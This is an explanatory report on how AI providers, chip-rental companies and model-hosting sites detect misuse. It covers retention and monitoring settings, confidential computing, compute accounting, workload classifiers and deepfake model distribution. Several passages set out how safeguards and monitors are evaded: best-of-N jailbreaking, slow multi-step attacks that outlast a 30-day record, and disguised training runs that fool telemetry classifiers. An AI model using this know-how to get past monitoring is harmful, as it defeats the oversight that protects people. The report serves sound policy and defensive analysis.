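By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs on its API customers for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. If a bank complains about phishing emails 17 days after a fraudster generated them, OpenAI can probably still look up what the fraudster asked for.

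Approved customers can choose between two stricter settings. Under modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of the logs, but customers can still use features that need storage. OpenAI keeps the files they upload and the conversations they save until someone deletes them. Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps content out of the logs, and it turns off the optional storage of responses. ZDR doesn't cover features that can't work without storage, such as batch jobs and fine-tuning.

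Neither setting hides the text from the provider's software. The model has to process a prompt to answer it, and classifiers can check the prompt at the same time. The provider also has account, billing and usage records. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR to enforce its usage policy. It might know, for example, that a law firm's account triggered a fraud classifier 12 times on Tuesday. If its automated systems flag a conversation, it may also keep the text for up to two years, even under ZDR, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Images that appear to show child sexual abuse are another exception to ZDR, because providers have to report them.

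OpenAI can also move a customer to a setting called Safety Retention for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. This is less intrusive than keeping everything for 30 days, but it won't help much against an attack made up of harmless-looking requests, because OpenAI keeps only what the classifiers flag. OpenAI also has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would warn a customer that was itself the attacker.

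### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for models of that class, on every platform that offered them. The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR) and wanted the new models. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, or for customers using its other models.

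Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* justified the rule partly by the threat of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker rewords the same request, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. It let employees see a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read the conversations using tools that blocked copying and downloading, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. The current version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives a flag only as an example of what can lead to human review, which leaves the company more discretion over when to review conversations.

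A 30-day record still misses slow attacks. Suppose an attack has five steps and a monitor must see three of them together to recognise it. An attacker who takes a step every 14 days will have three in the record by day 29, but one who waits 16 days between steps will never have more than two. To catch the slower attacker, a provider would have to store the text for longer or keep some other record of what each user has obtained, like the running inventory in Isak and Dressman's system.

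Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Some businesses also have rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A law firm, for example, can't easily let even a carefully selected Anthropic reviewer open a client's file.

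### Whether Bedrock data left AWS

The rule caused particular trouble on Amazon Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that for every earlier model on Bedrock, customers' data had stayed inside AWS and model developers never saw it. Many companies had approved Bedrock on that basis. To use Fable 5, they had to select a setting named "provider_data_share". AWS warned in its launch announcement that once customers opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Security analysts at Securosis objected that without this boundary, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

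Anthropic's help page gave a different account in June. It told Bedrock customers that the retained data would stay in their AWS environment.

The two companies now agree that the data stays in AWS. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Fable customers should use a newer setting, "aws_review". With this setting, AWS keeps their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, its own staff do any human review, and Anthropic doesn't receive the content. The older setting still works but no longer leads to any sharing. HKU SPACE's copy of AWS's launch post for the next model, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, suggests that AWS had made the change by 1 September.

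AWS now writes that it does not share content with developers "today", which leaves open whether it shared any during the summer, before the change. Customers who opted in had permitted this. Anthropic disabled both models from 12 June until 1 July, so any sharing would have happened in the first few days or after the models returned.

Bedrock customers can still refuse retention, but they lose access to some models. AWS ranks its retention settings from strictest to most permissive and blocks a request if the customer's setting is stricter than the model allows. A bank that has set its account to store nothing will get an error from Fable 5. It can still use Claude Opus 4.8, which doesn't require retention.

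### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. The system still needs stored conversations, but it changes who holds them and who can read them.

The ZDR version keeps the text on infrastructure that the customer controls. The other version, which OpenAI now calls Private Retention, keeps it in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI said in August that customers would control the encryption keys for text it stored and that its own staff would have no copy.

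In both versions, OpenAI's software scans the text, but its staff see only the type and severity of a suspected risk and use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates the full alert using its own records.

For example, someone using a bank's OpenAI account might ask for the parts of a phishing kit one at a time over several weeks. OpenAI's staff might see only that the account has a high-severity fraud alert. The bank's security team could open the conversations and discover that a colleague was preparing a phishing drill for employees, or that a thief was using a stolen API key. If it was a drill, the bank could send OpenAI the evidence to prevent a suspension.

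OpenAI's current settings include both versions. Customers who want the ZDR version must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. OpenAI may, with advance written notice, move a customer to Private Retention if it decides that a model is no longer eligible for that customer's ZDR or modified monitoring. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, but it rules out human review unless legally required. If only the customer has the keys, as OpenAI described in August, a legally required review would presumably need the customer's help.

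### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. To ease the transition, it gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready. For those customers, Anthropic gave up the kind of monitoring it had called necessary in June for several months. It may have considered large, well-known companies a low risk or feared losing them.

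EFS entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) explained in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that customers store prompts and outputs in their own cloud accounts. Once the text has moved there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Customers encrypt the text with their own keys, decide who can open it and keep an audit log of access.

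Automated systems then check a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. Anthropic runs these checks on its own platform. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs them, and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

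When the software detects a threat, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report from the company's storage or through an API, and no one at Anthropic has to review it. The customer now has to provide staff to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out.

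Customers can choose these protections separately. A customer that uses its own encryption keys but doesn't turn on fully automated review has not ruled out human review by Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer. The customer also loses some features, including batch processing and the agents that Anthropic hosts. Anthropic's documentation applies its right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years to ZDR arrangements but doesn't mention EFS by name, so customers may want to check how EFS affects that right.

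AWS says the temporary zero data retention for eligible Bedrock customers will last until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and it plans to let them use their own keys and storage.

The table shows the main settings as of December 2026. The provider's software can process the text under all of them.

| Setting | Where prompts and outputs are stored | What the provider's staff may see |
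|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | Logged content and classifier results |
| OpenAI, modified abuse monitoring | Only in features that need storage | Usage data and limited safety signals |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Nowhere, for eligible features | Usage data and limited safety signals |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's systems, if flagged | Flagged content |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Type and severity of an alert |
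| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | Type and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic, older ZDR | Nowhere, unless flagged | Classifier results and flagged content |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic's or the cloud company's systems | Content opened for review, usually after a flag |
| Anthropic, EFS with all options on | The customer's storage | No content |

In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted only the alert. Anthropic has since largely adopted OpenAI's position with EFS. Gogia's comments appear in 电脑商情在线's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), which also warns that ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer. A large bank can handle the extra work because it already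 has people who investigate suspicious behaviour by staff, but a start-up with 20 employees may have nobody to read an alert that arrives at night.

Both systems work best when the customer is honest and the attacker is a thief or a rogue employee. If the customer itself is running the fraud, an alert only warns it that the fraud has been detected. OpenAI can still suspend the account based on its own limited alert. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what the company would do if a customer ignored its Safety Cases, though Anthropic can still screen each request as it arrives. Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible customers, which should keep out most fraudsters but perhaps not a well-prepared front company.

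### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data while a computer stores or sends it. A program has to decrypt the data to work on it, and an administrator of the machine could then copy it from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The processor sets aside an isolated area, encrypts the area's memory and keeps the key inside the chip. The machine's owner can shut the program down but can't read the data it is working on.

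The customer also needs to know which program is running in the sealed area. Remote attestation provides a way to check from a distance:

1. As the program loads, the processor calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the customer has approved.
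4. If they match, the customer's computer releases the key that decrypts the data.

If the provider secretly added a line of code that sent prompts to its staff, the fingerprint would change and the customer's computer would withhold the key.

This technology can hide misuse. A fraudster could rent a sealed machine and use an open-weight model on it to write phishing emails, and the rental company would be unable to read them. A model service that sealed its machines without including a monitor would also be unable to read its customers' prompts.

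But a provider can put the monitor inside the sealed area with the model, where it can read everything and send out only an alert. Attestation lets the customer confirm that no other program receives the text, and lets the provider confirm that the customer hasn't removed the monitor.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that these tools can offer stronger and more auditable guarantees than a written policy. Tetali's talk for the computing association USENIX, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates.

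The provider has to update a monitor as attackers change their methods, which is difficult because each new version has a new fingerprint. If the customer approves every version automatically, attestation shows only that the provider is running software it chose itself. If the customer inspects each version first, its employees may learn how to avoid detection. An independent auditor could inspect the code for both sides, but would have to work fast enough not to delay urgent fixes.

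Customers who rely on attestation must also trust the chip. Researchers have broken several sealed systems by tampering with the hardware, and a provider has physical access to its own machines. Such an attack takes much more effort than opening a log file, so sealed systems still protect customers from a curious employee.

OpenAI's August preview and Anthropic's September announcement both promised automated reading and customer-controlled keys, but neither mentioned attestation. Customers can't tell from holding the key alone what the provider's software does with the text after decrypting it.

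### Whether automated reading is private

The Stack noted that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. A customer could reasonably object that this isn't privacy, because software the provider controls reads every conversation and the customer has to trust the provider about what that software does.

The objection also applies to ordinary ZDR, since the model and its classifiers have always processed the text. The new systems add a stored archive that software can reread, which the provider's monitoring didn't require anyone to keep under ordinary ZDR. An archive of everything a bank's staff asked an AI model in a month would be valuable to a hacker or to a lawyer suing the bank. Storing it in the bank's own cloud account is safer for the bank than leaving it with the provider, because the bank controls access and can contest a legal demand itself.

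The small size of the alerts limits what the provider's staff can learn. Suppose an alert gives one of eight activity types and one of four severity levels. That makes 32 possible alerts, or five bits of information, far too little to reproduce a legal memo. But if a law firm's account set off a high-severity biology alert, the provider's staff might still guess what one of the firm's clients was doing.

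Keeping alerts small also doesn't control what the software looks for. A provider, or a government with power over it, could change a detector for malware into one for discussions of a merger or a banned political group. A single bit per conversation would be enough to report a match. Sending every alert to the customer would make the change easier to notice, as long as the software didn't also send secret ones. Attestation with an outside audit would be a better defence because the auditor could see what the software was looking for.

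Both systems are a real improvement on 30 days of ordinary logs for a bank that mainly worries about a provider's employees reading its files or a break-in at the provider. They do much less for a customer that fears a government-ordered search. OpenAI's system covers only eligible business and API customers, not people with personal ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

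## What a company renting out processors can see

The argument over stored prompts concerns companies that run the model themselves. A company that rents out processors normally has only business records and hardware measurements, which it collects mainly to bill customers accurately and keep its machines working.

### From customer records to code

Heim and colleagues drew on six interviews with providers and on published privacy policies to work out what data these companies collect, which they divide into five layers. In the table, a node is a single computer in a data centre, often with several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

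| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by changing how the work runs |
| Node measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, by changing how the work runs |
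| Code and data | Software, training data, settings | Normally not | Providers don't normally see it |

Billing data is much harder to falsify than a name or card number because the provider assigns the machines and counts the hours itself. A customer can still lie about why it wants eight chips for a day.

The hardware measurements are fairly reliable too. The provider runs the power supply and the network, so it can measure a cluster's electricity use and internal traffic without touching the customer's software. To learn how busy each chip is, it has to read counters built into the chip, sometimes with a tool from the manufacturer. Some providers already do this to understand their customers' work and tune their services. To mislead the provider, a customer would have to rearrange the work, which would probably slow it down.

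A provider could answer most questions about misuse by inspecting a customer's code and data, but providers typically do this only if the customer agrees, the cluster's health depends on it or the law requires it. Customers have good reason to insist on this limit, because many AI companies rent machines from a cloud company that also trains competing models, and its staff could otherwise read their software.

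### Compute accounting

Egan and Heim's threshold scheme relies on estimating a customer's total use from its chip-hours. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. The formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also allows for chips running below their top speed:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It falls whenever a chip waits for data from memory or other chips.

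Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which California's SB 53 applies and at which Executive Order 14110 once required reports. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, it completes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second. The job therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 145 days on 20,000 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the bill would exceed $200 million, and no cloud company could overlook a customer of that size.

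The billing system supplies the number of chips and the time, but the provider has to assume a utilisation. If it assumes 40% and the customer achieves only 30%, its estimate of the computation used will be a third too high. It can improve the estimate by reading the chips' counters or measuring how much data moves in and out of their memory. Power draw also helps, though it doesn't rise in step with performance, so the provider has to calibrate it for each type of device.

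Even a rough estimate of a customer's total usage can rule out some large training runs, because no single job can exceed that total. A company that has used 10<sup>22</sup> operations all year can't have trained a model that required 10<sup>26</sup> on that provider's machines that year, though it might have used another provider's as well.

A regulator could also compare the total with what the customer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes checking that declared work accounts for a high enough share of all the computing used. If the developer in the example rented 69 million chip-hours but declared a training run that needed only 50 million, it would have 19 million left to explain. Those hours might have gone to failed runs and small experiments, or to a second model that the developer chose not to declare.

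Compute accounting is much less useful for small jobs. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on eight chips for a day takes 192 chip-hours, about one 360,000th of the large training run, and costs $576 at the same price per chip-hour. A clinic might spend that on a model that drafts discharge letters, and a fraudster might spend it on one that imitates a particular bank's emails. Their bills would look the same, and a large cloud company presumably sends many like them.

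Writing the emails takes even less computation. A model with 30 billion weights performs roughly 60 billion operations for each token it produces. Three hundred emails of 300 tokens each would need about 5.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, which one chip could complete in 14 seconds at 40% utilisation. Generating text is usually less efficient, but even at a tenth of the speed the job would take under three minutes. Any reporting threshold low enough to include this job would also include practically every customer.

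### Distinguishing training from inference

A provider may also want to know what kind of work a customer is doing, for example to check a claim that a large cluster is only serving a finished model. Workload classification means inferring this from billing data and hardware measurements. The size of the order is a useful first clue, since a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them is probably planning to train a large model. Training at that scale also tends to keep the chips steadily busy, and the nodes exchange data in regular patterns.

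During inference, a model makes a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Processing the same text therefore takes roughly three times as much computation in training as in inference, and correspondingly more energy. This gives a company renting out processors reason to expect training and inference to look different.

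Heim and colleagues cite early experiments in which classifiers reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre. They caution that researchers mostly generated their data by running the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They also think even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In April 2026 Ansari added that nobody had systematically tested whether customers could fool such a classifier.

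For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia processor, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference, and the rest included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines. Their software read nine standard counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the work, and they contain none of the customer's code or data.

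The classifier combined the votes of 400 decision trees and used 30 seconds of readings at a time to classify whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs that Rahman and Tajdari had kept out of its training data. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. It also scored above 99% on chip models that were not in its training data, though that data included similar programs running on other chips.

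More than 60% of those runs were training. If the share on a commercial cloud were far lower, most flags would be wrong, as in abuse monitoring. For example, if 10 of 1,000 customers were training models, the classifier would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 30 others. A provider could reduce these errors by checking only very large customers or by raising the confidence level required for a flag. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, using the classifier to check the declarations, and following up when the result is uncertain. That seems sensible, since a wrong flag would then lead to a question rather than a report.

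Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the classifier to detect the disguises. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on families of disguise it had not been trained on. In the hardest cases, where the evader knew how the previous version of the classifier worked, it caught only 43% to 87%. But when the training ran on several chips at once, it caught at least 99.6%, even with a new disguise. The results are therefore more reassuring about very large models, which can't be trained on a single chip, than about small fine-tuning jobs.

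### Whether the measurements can be trusted

In an ordinary rental, the customer controls its own programs but not the hardware or the system software underneath, so the provider can generally rely on the counters. A developer that owns its data centre controls everything, including the software that reads the counters, so it could send a regulator invented numbers or replay old readings from permitted work.

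In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a measurement that doesn't depend on the operator's software. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models absent from its training data.

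The researchers then recorded 680 more traces of training that they had disguised as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three but not that one. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises. For the most difficult one, it caught 48% to 88%, until the researchers added a rule that raised this to at least 98%. All the disguises slowed the training, by 28% to 69%. The delay would be a serious problem for a developer racing to finish a leading model, but someone with a small job might accept it.

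The result comes from one chip and models with at most 21 billion weights, a much smaller scale than a data centre with 20,000 chips. A regulator would also need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for when neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted, but these give only statistical signs that a chip is in use. A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would be more convenient. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to reach data centres.

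More detailed measurements may also reveal more than the kind of work a processor is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. One temperature reading a second is harmless by comparison, but a regulator that installed fast probes would need rules about how it could use the recordings.

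### Why these methods don't reveal misuse

A rental company that could classify workloads perfectly by their power use would learn only that a phishing fraudster was running a model rather than training one. Writing a fraudulent email takes the same kind of computation as writing an honest one, so the chip uses about the same amount of power for both.

The methods are therefore much better suited to rules about quantities. For the US rule on remote access to chips, for example, chip counts and ownership records are close to what an investigator needs. Laws against fraud and hacking depend on content and intent, which the provider doesn't measure.

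*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers monitoring for unusual amounts of inference, which could in principle expose someone using AI to search large amounts of code for security flaws. It concludes that it is uncertain whether such use would look exceptional to a cloud provider, or would continue to. If it did, a security company checking its clients' software would look equally exceptional. The paper also considers automated monitoring of content on rented machines, but says this might require advances in confidential computing and calls its legal and commercial viability at the necessary scale doubtful.

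The rental company therefore depends on outside tips, but its records can help it investigate them. If a bank traces a phishing campaign to an internet address at a data centre, the company can look up who was renting the machine at the time, how they paid and what else they have rented.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's decision in 2025 to cut off services to an Israeli military unit shows how such an investigation can work. The case involved stored data and AI services as well as rented processors, but Microsoft faced the same restriction because it had promised not to look at its customer's content.

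In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The outlets relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, but they did not show how much of it belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

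Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli defence ministry. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. After the August report, which Microsoft said contained "additional and precise allegations", it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

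On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. According to his message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), the reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith wrote that Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content at any point. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* later stated that Covington and its technical consultants had not accessed it either, and that Covington's findings had not changed.

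Storage records alone could hardly have led Microsoft to this decision. They can show that a ministry is keeping a huge amount of data in the Netherlands, but an archive of drone footage or office backups might produce a similar bill. The journalists supplied the allegation that the data consisted of phone calls. Smith thanked the Guardian and noted that its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The reviewers in May probably had access to many of the same business records, but they had no allegation specific enough to test against them.

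According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft's engineers also worked with Unit 8200 daily at one stage, giving the company a source of evidence that few rental companies have with a small customer. An intelligence source cited by the magazine thought the project's purpose was obvious to executives of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, even if nobody stated it. Microsoft rejected allegations that its leadership had been involved in or supported the project. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft also investigated whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. When a fraudster rents one machine through a website, no engineers are assigned to the account, so the company has only its automatic records.

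Microsoft declined to read the data, which kept its promise to the customer but left the central facts unsettled. The Decoder points out that nobody in the investigation examined what the military had stored or how it had used it. Microsoft therefore acted on a well-supported suspicion. It gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms, which was some protection against a mistake. A company may reasonably withdraw a service on such a suspicion, though a court would want more evidence before punishing anyone.

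The decision came too late to affect the archive much. According to Guardian reporting in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2025), the unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft disabled anything. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The military kept its access to other Microsoft services.

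Microsoft has since announced five changes. It will examine national security contracts more closely before signing them, review how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries, and revisit its policies as circumstances change. It is also giving staff more guidance on acceptable uses and has opened a channel where they can report concerns anonymously. None of these changes involves reading customers' content or collecting more measurements from their machines.

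## Sites and stores that distribute models and AI apps

A model-hosting site cannot see or stop what people do with a model after downloading it, so it has to act earlier than a company that rents out processors, which can switch off a machine that a customer is misusing. The site can refuse an upload, label a model as adult material, make people ask for access or take the model down. App stores have similar powers over apps.

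Sexual deepfakes, fake sexual images or videos of real people, show how distributors use these powers. A man who wants a fake nude picture of a colleague might install a "nudify" app, which alters an ordinary photo to make the person in it appear undressed. Or he might download an open-weight image model and run it at home. The model alone couldn't reproduce the colleague's likeness, so he would add a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that lets a model reproduce a particular face or style. Making an adapter can take as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a home computer, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). Many people use the base image models for harmless pictures, so hosting sites have mostly aimed their rules at adapters and other specialised versions.

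### How many deepfake models people shared

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image generators. Nearly all of them were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Hawkins and colleagues also examined about 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face more closely, 96% of which depicted women. Some of the subjects were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

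The study can't show how many sexual images people made. Only 14.5% of the Celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and very few were tagged "nude", but uploaders had reason to avoid such tags because Civitai already banned sexual depictions of real people. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one copy can produce thousands of images or none.

One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Banning the most active accounts would therefore have slowed the supply, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, but not ended it.

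### What the distributors' rules cover

| Distributor | Current rule | How it applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Bans sexual content made without explicit consent | Largely in response to reports |
| GitHub | Bans projects designed for or promoting such content | Judges each project in context |
| Civitai | Bans all models and images of real people | Deleted existing models in 2025 |
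| Apple | Bans apps that generate non-consensual intimate images | Reviews apps before listing; removes violators |
| Google Play | Bans apps that claim to undress people | Suspends violators; blocks some search terms |

GitHub, where programmers share code, has dealt with deepfake tools since at least 2019, when it removed copies of an app called DeepNude. The Daily Dot reported that copies continued to spread elsewhere. GitHub proposed its current rule in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), which also aimed to protect research. To decide whether a project breaks the rule, GitHub may consider the project's configuration, marketing, instructions and links to other sites.

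Campaigners complained in 2023 that the page for DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program on GitHub, sent visitors to MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes. In the public comments on GitHub's rule, the developer replied that the page had no working links to intimate content. The comments also included an objection that removals would drive researchers underground and leave nothing to train deepfake detectors on. In April 2025, *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* still listed DeepFaceLab as the most popular tool on GitHub for making non-consensual sexual images.

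GitHub's approach lets researchers publish face-swapping code in good faith. But it depends more on how a developer advertises a program than on what the program can do, so a careful developer can comply by rewriting the description. Civitai's old policy had a similar gap because it covered the sample pictures on a model's page. An adapter with fully clothed samples could stay up even if its users wanted it for pornography.

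Hugging Face's policy is harder to interpret. Hawkins and colleagues thought it banned any depiction of a person without consent, and they still found almost 200 deepfake models on the site in December 2024. Reporters at the technology site 404 Media found nothing in the policy that expressly banned models of real people. Uploaders can also add a "Not For All Audiences" label, which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a way to spare visitors sexual or violent material they didn't ask for, but the label doesn't protect the people depicted.

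### Reports, removals and copies

Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face by choosing a reason and writing a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the site then opens a public discussion. This works much better for a dispute about a faulty model than for a complaint from a woman who has found an adapter that generates images of her and doesn't want to draw attention to it.

Hugging Face staff also act on private reports. In one case, an employee posting as no-mad in *Illegal or restricted content* flagged an app over images in its gallery. The app's owners could still edit it, and the employee offered to reinstate it once they removed the offending images or added safeguards. In more serious cases, Hugging Face can delete the content and close the account.

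Clear violations of the policy are "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that some models for making sexual images of celebrities stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Many of the models of real people on Hugging Face had come from Civitai. When Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would delete such models, it gave uploaders a short time to retrieve them. Users organised on Discord to save the models and put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the files generic names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model's new address.

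That website identified models by their hashes, the same kind of digital fingerprint that remote attestation uses. Hugging Face could in principle compare the hashes of new uploads with those of models that Civitai had deleted. This would catch exact copies with little effort, though an uploader could avoid detection by altering the file slightly.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the re-uploads that 404 Media found amount to at most a tenth of them. Others may have survived on private computers or less visible sites. Someone searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not have found the disguised copies, so the deletion probably put off casual users. Determined users still had many models to choose from. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan community that makes images of real people, collected 4,216 working links to models, 1,451 of which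 the publishers had labelled as sexual or otherwise explicit.

Hugging Face can see much more when a model runs on its own site, as it does in Spaces, small apps that visitors use in a browser without downloading the model. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined popular Spaces and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. AI Forensics also prompted nine leading image-editing models to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did.

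The monitored requests may not be typical of Hugging Face as a whole, but the missing checks are hard to excuse. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tested Spaces and identified those that could produce such images. Hugging Face could run a similar test without reading anyone's private requests.

### What gating and licences achieve

Gating a model means that people must request access before downloading it. This gives the publisher a contact list, deters some casual users and may help an investigator later. But one approved person can post the weights elsewhere, where others can download them without requesting access.

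Licences have a similar weakness. Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with terms of use and a filter for explicit pictures. Users could switch the filter off by editing the code, and Kamachee and colleagues call such terms of use effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. They found that five of ten popular families of open-weight video models had licences prohibiting non-consensual intimate images. One of the five, Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 46% of the model search results they counted in explicit Reddit communities, compared with 24% in ordinary ones.

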